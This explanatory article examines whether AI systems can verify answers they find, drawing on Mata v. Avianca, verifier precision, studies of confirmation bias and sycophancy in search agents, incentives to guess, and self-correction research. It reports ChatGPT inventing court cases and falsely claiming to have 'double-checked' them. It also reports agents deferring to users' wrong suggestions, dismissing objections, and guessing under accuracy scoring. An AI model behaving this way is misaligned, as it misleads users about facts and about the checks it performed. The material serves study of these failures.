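# Can a System Reliably Verify the Answers Its Own Search Has Found?

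## What does it mean for a system to verify an answer it has found?

Answer verification is the step at which a system accepts or rejects an answer before anyone relies on it. It matters particularly for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They answer questions using what they learned in training, documents that a search fetches for them, or searches they run themselves. Each method can produce a wrong answer that reads like a right one. Checking the answer may catch the error or repeat it, depending on who or what does the checking and what evidence is available.

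*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is an early, well-documented case of a check that repeated the error. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyers responded by citing judicial decisions in his favour, at least six of which did not exist. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who wrote the response, had got them from ChatGPT. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine".

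Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case, and the answer was yes. When he asked for the source, the reply, which the legal site Mondaq reprints, included the words "Upon double-checking" and listed the case as available in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. Schwartz gave the court conflicting accounts of when this exchange took place. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, his firm, and Peter LoDuca, the colleague who had signed the court filing.

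ChatGPT had not double-checked the case. It had no means of doing so, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out at the time in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023). OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?*, a help page for the version built on the model GPT-3.5, describes the product as "not connected to the internet". The model produced both the case and the assurance that it was real from what it had learned in training, without searching any documents.

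### Recall, retrieval and search

A language model stores what it has learned as numbers called parameters. To write an answer, it repeatedly computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, picks one and adds it to the text. This often recovers a fact. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave a model the opening "The Sun" in a passage about a novelist, and it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* without any document to consult. The model responds to a request for a court decision in the same way, producing a plausible case name, volume and page number. If the citation is wrong, no failed lookup reveals the error, because the model looks nothing up.

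In May 2023, Willison asked ChatGPT for a summary of *Varghese*. Sometimes it produced a realistic fake, and sometimes it replied that it "couldn't find any information" about the case. The second reply was better, but neither came from a search.

Retrieval adds documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the method that Lewis and colleagues introduced, a program first fetches passages and a language model then writes its answer from them. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One component, the retriever, turned the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picked the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. The language model received the question together with a retrieved passage. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is approximately

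p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages *z*. The term p(z | x) measures how well a passage matches the question, and p(y | x, z) how readily the model would write that answer with the passage in front of it. Neither term estimates whether the passage is right.

A system that retrieves passages can still answer from the model's memory. On one set of questions, the system answered 11.8% correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Answers from memory can also be wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval.

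A search agent issues its own queries, chooses what to open and decides when to stop. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* contrasts this with traditional RAG, which fetches documents in a single round. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans the research and hands parts of it to other agents, which search, assess the results and adjust their next query. The lead agent combines their findings and either orders more searching or ends the search. Another agent then reads the documents and the report to place the citations.

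All three methods are now available through similar chat windows. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that ChatGPT's search tools are on by default, and that replies without search still rely on training alone. When a user asks such a system to check its answer, it may therefore run a new search or only recall more from training, and the user should check which one occurred.

### Four things a check may establish

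Checking an answer that cites a source may establish that the source exists, that it supports the claim, that the claim is true, or that the answer is complete. Each of these checks requires different work, and passing one is weak evidence of passing another.

The easiest thing to verify is whether a cited case exists. *Varghese* was cited to the Federal Reporter, which has a different case at that location. The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-generated errors, and its entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated authorities. The database grew from 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,184 by October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill. That growth may reflect wider use of AI and closer attention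 from judges as well as more errors, and a count of decisions doesn't measure the error rate per filing.

A source supports the claim it is cited for if it states or implies that claim. Charlotin codes failures of support separately from fabrications, as false quotations or misrepresented cases. *Mata* also had such failures. The fake *Varghese* opinion cited the real Supreme Court decision *Begier v. IRS* on how a bankruptcy affects time limits, but Castel found that *Begier* does not discuss that subject. Someone checking only whether the cited case existed would have missed the problem, because finding it required reading the decision.

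A claim can be false even when its source exists and supports it. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain put a page on his own website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then credited him with skill at eating hot dogs. A citation to that page would lead to a real source that supports the claim, even though the claim was made up. To discover that, a verifier has to check something beyond the page, such as the results of an actual contest.

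It is easy to report that a claim is true when one has only checked that a source supports it. When Anthropic graded its research agents for "factual accuracy", it checked whether their claims matched their sources. This test is useful, but an agent can pass it by accurately summarising a bad source. Human testers noticed that early versions of the agents favoured search-optimised content farms over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers, and Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions. A claim can also be true even if its citation is invented.

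Completeness concerns what the answer leaves out. Anthropic's example is a request for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A list with one company missing could be true and well supported in every line and still be wrong as an answer. In legal research, the missing item may be a contrary decision. Castel noted that there was no evidence LoDuca had asked Schwartz whether he had found contrary precedent. Completeness is usually the hardest of the four to check, because the verifier needs some idea of what the search missed.

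### How good is a check?

A candidate answer is one that a search has produced but nobody has yet accepted or rejected. The generator is the model or component that proposes it. The verifier is the model, program or person that accepts or rejects it. In self-verification, one model does both jobs, in the same conversation or a new one. Schwartz tried to use self-verification when he asked ChatGPT about *Varghese*.

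The false acceptance rate, α, is the share of wrong candidates that a verifier accepts. The true acceptance rate, β, is the share of correct candidates that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and this is the figure that matters to a user who sees only the accepted answers. Suppose a generator produces 100 candidates, of which 60 are correct:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
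|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong candidates | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Here β is 54/60, or 0.9, and α is 12/40, or 0.3. Precision is 54/66, about 82%. Without the check the user would have received answers that were right 60% of the time, so the verifier has done real work, at the price of six correct answers thrown away. If π stands for the share of candidates that are correct, then

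precision = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

which falls when correct candidates are rare, even if the verifier is as good as before.

When α equals β, the formula reduces to π, so the check adds no information, however many answers it rejects. A verifier that approves everything is the extreme case, with both rates at 1. We cannot estimate ChatGPT's rates in 2023 from a single exchange about *Varghese*, but LoDuca's review shows how a verifier can end up with equal rates. He checked the response for style and read none of the cases cited in it, so his approval could not depend on whether they were real.

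Precision also limits the accuracy of systems that try again after a rejection. In rejection sampling, a generator keeps producing candidates until the verifier accepts one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a comparison of 37 models on nine sets of problems, notes that with unlimited attempts the expected accuracy of this procedure equals the verifier's precision. If each candidate had an independent 60% chance of being correct, a system using the verifier in the table would end up right about 82% of the time. More attempts would not raise that figure, because the verifier could also accept a wrong candidate on any retry.

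### What "motivated to find" means for a machine

A system is "motivated to find" if its design makes it more likely to return an answer than to return nothing, even when the evidence is poor. It doesn't need to have feelings about the result. The retriever in Lewis and colleagues' system is a very simple example, because it fetches a fixed number of best-matching passages for every question, even when Wikipedia has nothing useful on the subject. Three parts of a larger system can also make it favor returning an answer.

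Schwartz's first instruction to ChatGPT was to "argue that" a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for claims like Mata's. Later prompts included "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases". None of the prompts asked for cases against the argument, and all of them assumed that supporting cases existed. In Castel's words, the chatbot "complied by making them up".

Another is the reward in training, the signal that makes some outputs more likely in future. For question answering, Lewis and colleagues trained their system on pairs of questions and answers to give the recorded answer a higher probability. This training gives no credit for a justified "I don't know". They also trained the system on FEVER, a test in which it must label a claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information there. In FEVER, withholding a verdict is sometimes correct, and this proved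 difficult to get right. The system labelled 72.5% of claims correctly with all three labels and 89.5% in a version without the "not enough information" label, though part of that gap must come from having fewer labels to choose from.

According to its help page, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT partly on people's preferences between replies. The effect depends on what the people comparing the replies can see. Someone who has no time to look up a case may well prefer a reply with three citations to one that reports none, and the training then favours citations whether or not they are real.

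The last is the rule for stopping. Anthropic's research loop ends when the lead agent decides it has gathered enough information. In early versions, some agents kept searching when they already had enough, and some searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. If the loop can end only when the system finds something, a question with no answer will make it search forever or accept a poor candidate. A limit on effort helps, and Anthropic added guidelines such as three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding. But a system that reaches its limit also needs to be able to report that it found nothing.

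### Ways to separate finding from checking

Other checks in *Mata* worked. Willison recounts that Avianca's lawyers couldn't find *Varghese* on Westlaw, and that its docket number belonged to a different case in PACER, the federal courts' online records system. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that no one named Varghese had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010.

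These checks differed from Schwartz's question to ChatGPT in several respects at once, so the case cannot show which difference mattered. Experiments can vary them one at a time:

- Time. The check is a step of its own, after the search has ended.
- Context. The verifier works in a fresh context, a new session in which it does not see the conversation or search that produced the answer.
- Model. A different model does the checking. This should help less if the two models have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same cases.
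- Evidence. The verifier consults something the generator did not use, such as a court's own records, an independent source or a calculation.

A system can have some of these without the others. Anthropic's citation agent is separate in time because it starts after the research ends, but it works from the documents the research collected. If those documents are wrong, placing citations accurately will not correct them.

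Other evidence does not help a verifier who explains it away. Before at least one of the submissions that relied on *Varghese*, Schwartz had looked for the full text of the case and failed to find it. He told Castel that he had thought the case might be unpublished or difficult to access.

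## How does the drive to find an answer distort search and judgement?

Like Schwartz, a search system can settle on a wrong answer and stick to it. If it keeps searching until a candidate passes a check, wrong answers accumulate among those that pass, even when the check applies the same standard to every candidate. The system may also gather mostly supporting evidence if it starts from a guess. And if its training gave credit only for right answers, that training rewarded guessing over returning nothing.

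### Searching until something passes

By the precision formula given earlier, a verifier's precision is lowest when correct candidates are rare. Suppose a hard search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are correct (π = 0.05). A fairly good verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates (β = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (α = 0.1) would accept 45 correct candidates and 95 wrong ones, so only 45 of the 140 accepted answers, about 32%, would be right. If the verifier instead accepted half of the wrong candidates (α = 0.5), it would accept 475 wrong ones along with the same 45 correct ones, and precision would drop to about 9%.

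On an easy search, where 60% of candidates are correct, the verifier with α = 0.1 would reach a precision of 93%. The verifier is no worse on the hard search. It just meets 19 wrong candidates for every correct one, and each is another chance to make a mistake. Writing the formula as odds makes this plainer:

odds that an accepted answer is right = π/(1 − π) × β/α

In the hard search, the odds that a candidate is right start at 1 to 19, and acceptance by the verifier multiplies them by nine. For nine in ten accepted answers to be right, it would have to multiply them by 171. If β stays at 0.9, the verifier would have to accept only about one in 190 wrong candidates.

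Some searches have no correct answer, as when an agent is asked to find a source that doesn't exist. Any candidate the verifier accepts is then wrong, and a longer search makes such an error more likely. If the verifier has an independent 10% chance of accepting each wrong candidate, the chance that it has accepted at least one after *n* candidates is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after ten candidates and 88% after twenty.

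The formula treats all wrong candidates as equally easy to reject, which overstates the verifier's reliability. A search engine ranks pages by how well they match the question, so the wrong candidates near the top are often near misses, such as the right person in the wrong year. Running the same check again may not help, since an error that passes once may pass every time.

All of this can happen even when a verifier judges each candidate on fair evidence. A search that starts from a guess can also distort the evidence, making a wrong candidate easier to accept.

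### Testing a guess with cases that fit it

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that this triple followed a hidden rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other triples, and an experimenter told them whether each one fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "each number is two more than the last" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear yes both times, and grow more confident in the wrong rule. Trying 1, 2, 5 would have refuted the guess, because the experimenter would have said yes to a triple that doesn't go up by twos.

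Six of the 29 people got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 eventually found it, according to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), by Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues. The six who were right the first time had averaged 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected in 1987 that trying cases that fit a guess is not necessarily a sign of bias. A fitting case can refute the guess whenever the guess covers something that the true rule excludes. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers", the triple 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes it. In Wason's task, the typical guess lay entirely inside the rule, so every fitting case got a yes. Looking for what a guess predicts is often sensible, provided the search can fail.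 Avianca's lawyers did this when they looked up *Varghese* on Westlaw, where a real case should have appeared.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of Wason's task to eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, for a total of eleven configurations. Each game opened with a triple that fitted four different rules, one of them the hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule, proposed a triple and was told whether that triple fitted the hidden rule. In one of the paper's examples, the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even, and the opening triple is 12, −36, −36. The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a yes each time, and repeats its guess.

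Across 80 games per configuration, every configuration tested more triples that fitted its guess than triples that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ran from 0.14 to 0.72. Success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and configurations with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. One-sided testing explains only part of this variation, because switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Most of the hidden rules were also broad, and fitting cases are least informative for broad rules, so the same habit may do less harm on other problems.

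The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of the last triple and test a triple with the opposite feature. "Dual-Goal" tells it to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. In the six configurations with reasoning, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites helped slightly on average, but Dual-Goal cut the success rate of Qwen3-32B from 33% to 10%.

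Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the tests it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, so that it no longer needed the instruction. The training also helped with competition mathematics. With up to five retries after a wrong answer, the trained model solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% for the original. The gain for the 32B model was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers told the model whenever its answer was wrong, so the result measures only how well it finds a different answer after someone else has spotted the error.

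### Starting from a wrong answer

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tracked which documents search agents found, opened and ignored. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents of a sentence or two. Because the people and events were invented, an agent could hardly answer from memory. It could run a keyword search, which returned up to three results with short snippets, and open a document to read it in full.

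In 200 of these worlds, three documents supported the correct answer and three supported a wrong one. The evidence for the correct answer was stronger because it came from first-hand records from the time, while the wrong answer rested on later attributions. One question asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In the comparison condition, the agent received only the question. In the other, the user also said they believed the author was Maren Corvane, which was wrong, and added "but I'm not sure — can you check?" The agent could search or open a document up to eight times in total.

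The table compares the two conditions. "Contrary evidence" means a document that supports the correct answer. The first three columns of figures are in percentage points, and a negative number means the agent retrieved or opened such documents slightly more often after the wrong suggestion.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Fall in retrieving contrary evidence | Fall in opening it | Share adopting the wrong suggestion after opening it |
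|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

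A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison.

The two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, mostly went wrong while searching. Luna retrieved contrary evidence in 76% of trials without the suggestion and in about 20% with it. The share of its queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. When Luna or Sol opened a contrary document, they seldom adopted the wrong name. Xiao and Yu point out that the keyword search favours documents containing the query's words, so a model that merely repeats the user's wording will retrieve one-sided results. The experiment can't separate that effect from a preference for confirming evidence.

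With the suggestion, Qwen3-Next usually had a contrary document in its results but didn't open it. It opened one in about 26% of trials, compared with 58% without the suggestion. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened contrary documents nearly as often with the suggestion as without it, but still lost accuracy. After opening evidence against a wrong name, MiniMax still adopted that name in 45% of trials with the suggestion and 23% without it.

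These models may have been deferring to the user. Xiao and Yu say that their results are compatible with confirmation bias, trust in the user, or sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whoever is asking. Two further conditions give some support to deference. When the user suggested the correct answer, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points. When the agent had to state its own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed much less, and the only detectable change was an improvement in GLM-5. But the agents' hypotheses differed from the user's in content and were sometimes right, so the comparison is not conclusive. Under any of these explanations, it makes sense for a user who wants a claim checked to ask the question without giving the suspected answer.

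Xiao and Yu also tested two instructions, one at a time, on six of the models while keeping the wrong suggestion in place. The first, to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering, raised accuracy by 40 points for Sol, about 30 for Luna and GLM-5, and 23 for Qwen3-Next. The second, to read at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen, helped less. It raised accuracy by 21 points for Sol and had no clear effect for Qwen3-Next. The wrong suggestion had not lowered Sonnet 4.6's accuracy, which stayed about the same with the added instructions.

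MiniMax got worse under both instructions, by 10.5 points when told to look for contrary evidence and by 12.5 when told to read both sides. Yet under the first instruction it opened contrary documents more often, by 7 points. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more of them. A log of which documents an agent opened is therefore poor evidence that it weighed them. These trials were reported as exploratory.

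### First results and dead ends

The order of search results can have a similar effect without any hint from the user. In another 200 worlds, Xiao and Yu made the first page of results contain one document supporting the correct answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They varied only whether the correct or the wrong answer's document came first. The agent had three actions, enough to search once and read both of those documents.

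Putting the wrong document first made the nine models with a detected effect adopt the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 points (GLM-5) to 66 points (MiniMax). Missing responses left the result for Fable 5 uncertain. When the wrong document was listed first, Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the correct document, but it did in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't open it. MiniMax adopted the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the correct document. The lower figures need some care because several models often declined to choose. GLM-5 declined in 89% of trials, which left few in which it could adopt the wrong answer.

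When the researchers instead put the full text of all the relevant documents in the prompt, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The exception, Qwen3-Next, shifted by 7.5 points. This suggests that models are more sensitive to order when they have to search than when they are given all the relevant documents. But the two set-ups also differed in how much evidence the model saw and how much effort it took to read, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of searching.

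An agent's earlier search steps can also keep it on the wrong trail. The researchers wrote a history of ten search steps along a dead-end trail into the agent's context and asked it to continue. They then recorded whether any later search switched to the trail that led to the answer. A comparison history had the same length and structure but contained neutral documents. Qwen3-Next switched to the useful trail in 100% of trials with no history, 87% with the neutral history, and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often with the dead-end history than with the neutral one. MiniMax, which had done badly on the other tests, showed no effect.

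People can be reluctant to abandon work they have already done. This sunk-cost effect can depend on feeling responsible for the work, but Xiao and Yu found no sign of that dependence in the models. The models were affected by what the history contained, and it made no detectable difference whether Xiao and Yu described the earlier steps as the agent's own or as another assistant's notes. If that is right, telling a model that someone else wrote an answer should help less than removing the failed search from its context.

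Because an invented history is somewhat artificial, the researchers also ran a version in which agents reached the dead end through their own searches, the first five of which returned rigged results. The main danger in this version was stopping early. Many agents never made a sixth search, though most of those that did then changed course. Qwen3-Next reached an unrigged search in only 25 trials (12.5%) and changed course in 24 of them.

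### Evidence that makes no difference

The fictional documents in those experiments were very short, and the agents took only a few steps. The same gap between having evidence and using it appears in longer investigations. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) examined agents that ran experiments to diagnose a fault. Of 6,596 experiments, 24.1% could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation. Random selection would have given 19.2%, so the agents only weakly preferred informative experiments.

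The agents came across informative results anyway in nearly every session, and the median agent ran another 16 experiments after the first one. Most still settled on the wrong diagnosis even though they had the evidence they needed, so running more experiments would have helped them little.

An agent can state the right objection and then dismiss it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that tested a hypothesis about detecting slips by building artificial data. It found that no model exceeded 85% accuracy on the data and declared the hypothesis refuted. In its write-up, the agent called it "plausible" that the artificial data were harder than real data, but dismissed the concern with three arguments that did not address it. An earlier version of its data, with larger slips, had produced 100% accuracy. This single case doesn't show how common the failure is, but a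 reader who saw only that the agent had discussed an alternative explanation might have thought it had checked carefully.

### Why guessing pays

Training and testing also affect whether a system will report that it found no answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models guess partly because the tests used to compare them reward guessing.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is

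c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c

while declining scores 0. Any chance of being right, however small, makes answering the better choice. Kalai and colleagues compare it to an exam on which a student loses nothing by guessing. They looked at ten widely used tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was partial.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a mistake costs *L* points, the expected score for answering is

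c − (1 − c)L

which is above zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. A model that is 30% sure expects 0.3 points for a guess under ordinary scoring and loses 0.4 on average when a mistake costs one point.

A model with a search tool still has an incentive to guess. Search will raise *c* for many questions, but when it finds nothing convincing, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting failure. We would also expect *c* to be low after a hard search, where the precision of accepted answers is already poor.

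The effect on rankings can be large. In a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini was right about 43% of the time when it gave an answer, against 21% for o4-mini. When the instructions told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead on accuracy too, so its lower score had come from declining to answer rather than from weaker recall of facts.

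The same scoring makes a useful verifier look harmful. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, the verifier accepted 54 of the 60 correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The system scores 60 points without the verifier and 54 with it, because it loses six points for the correct answers the verifier rejected and gains none for the 28 errors the verifier caught. If the scoring also deducts a point for each wrong answer given, the system scores 60 − 40 = 20 without the verifier and 54 − 12 = 42 with it.

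Kalai and colleagues found this pattern in four leading models of the time. They had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, they replaced the model's answer with "I don't know". The check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a one-point penalty for each mistake, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and improved the other three models' scores.

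They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can decide whether to guess. With the scoring stated, the check helped all four models at every penalty tested. When mistakes carried no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of declining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was three or nine points, even though the instructions gave the scoring, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty therefore isn't enough if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

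These experiments show which systems a scoring rule favours. They didn't involve retraining a model under a different rule, so they can't show how much of today's guessing came from the old rule. Results from search agents partly fit the argument. According to *BAPO* (2026), agents become more accurate on complex questions when trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to make successful behaviour more likely. But these agents almost never say "I don't know", even when the evidence is insufficient.

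A small experiment in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) shows how much accuracy an agent can gain by submitting an answer instead of none. One agent had run out of steps in 98 episodes of a task without answering. When the researchers forced it to submit something, it got 21 of them right, and its accuracy rose from 58.8% to 63.0%. It still failed the other 77, but accuracy doesn't penalize a wrong answer any more than a missing one. A user who acted on the forced answers could easily be worse off than one who got no answer.

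Reinforcement learning does not always make agents answer too soon, however. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) found that agents trained this way answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of their searches. But Search-R1, one of the four agents it examined in detail, answered in only 8.5% of the situations where it already had strong evidence, though it was the most accurate of the four when it did.

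Changing the reward is a more direct test. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models moderate credit for answering "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

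## Can a model recognise its own mistakes by looking again?

Rewarding "I don't know" helps only if a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The method that needs the fewest resources is to have the same model look at its answer again, without new documents, tools or any hint about whether it was right. Schwartz did this when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. The model can then estimate how likely the answer is to be right, or replace it. Early results were encouraging for estimates but poor for replacements.

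### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. They asked a model a question, gave its answer back to it to label true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". They wanted this probability to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers rated at 70% would be correct.

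The ratings were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. Larger models rated their answers more accurately. But models tended to find their own answers more plausible, which made the task harder. Models did better when they saw several of their other answers to the same question before judging one of them. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question at all. These predictions were partly useful on new kinds of task, but poorly calibrated.

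A year later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, let models replace their answers. Each model answered a question, wrote a review of its answer, then answered again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

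Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test rose to 89.7%. Another reported gain, on a constrained writing task, came from a weak first prompt. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

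### Why a second look can lower accuracy

Self-correction combines a check with another search. To repair a wrong answer, the model must reject it and then find the right one. To spoil a right answer, it only has to reject it and give a different one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the result as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

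where A is the share of first answers that are right. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils.

Two of Zhang's results show how much A, the model's starting accuracy, matters. Llama-3.1-8B, tested on GSM8K, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, tested on yes/no questions from BoolQ, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger model only 5.4%. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points, while the larger model's fell by 1.1. The smaller model started at 17% accuracy, so it had many errors to correct. The larger model started at 89%, and it corrected 122 answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones.

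At 89% accuracy, revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate is more than eight times the harm rate, and at GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, the recovery rate has to be more than 21 times as high. A more accurate model therefore needs a much better check before it can safely overwrite its own answers.

Zhang tested 29 open models, though not all on every test or with the same procedure. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. When eleven models revised the same BoolQ answers under five different instructions, all five lowered average accuracy, though a neutral instruction lowered it least. Pressing the models to switch answers introduced more errors than it corrected. These results fit Huang and colleagues' explanation that asking a model to look for problems gives it no new information about the question but may still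 push it towards a different answer.

The larger Llama model's second look was still somewhat useful as a check. On a yes/no question, changing the answer means rejecting it. Excluding any unreadable replies, the model accepted 94.6% of its right answers (β) and 65% of its wrong ones (α). If the system had withheld the 281 answers the model changed, 92.4% of the rest would have been right, up from 89.3%. The system lost accuracy because it replaced those answers instead of withholding them.

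### The same error in someone else's message

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error, such as the answer 3 to the question 1 + 1, in two places. In one condition, Tsui put the error in the model's own reply and let the model continue. In the other, Tsui put it in the user's message and had the model reply.

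The errors came from three sets: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 school maths problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 solutions to harder maths problems containing real errors made by language models. The table gives average accuracy after the error. The last column shows the accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

| Test | Error in the model's reply | Same error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
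|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the difference the "self-correction blind spot" and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared as the model's own. The gap was smaller for two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding "Wait" cut the average gap in the open models by 89.3%.

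Training data explains much of the gap. The typical example in the usual datasets for training chat models contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets produced by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, the gap shrank by 76%, even though over 98% of the examples were not about maths.

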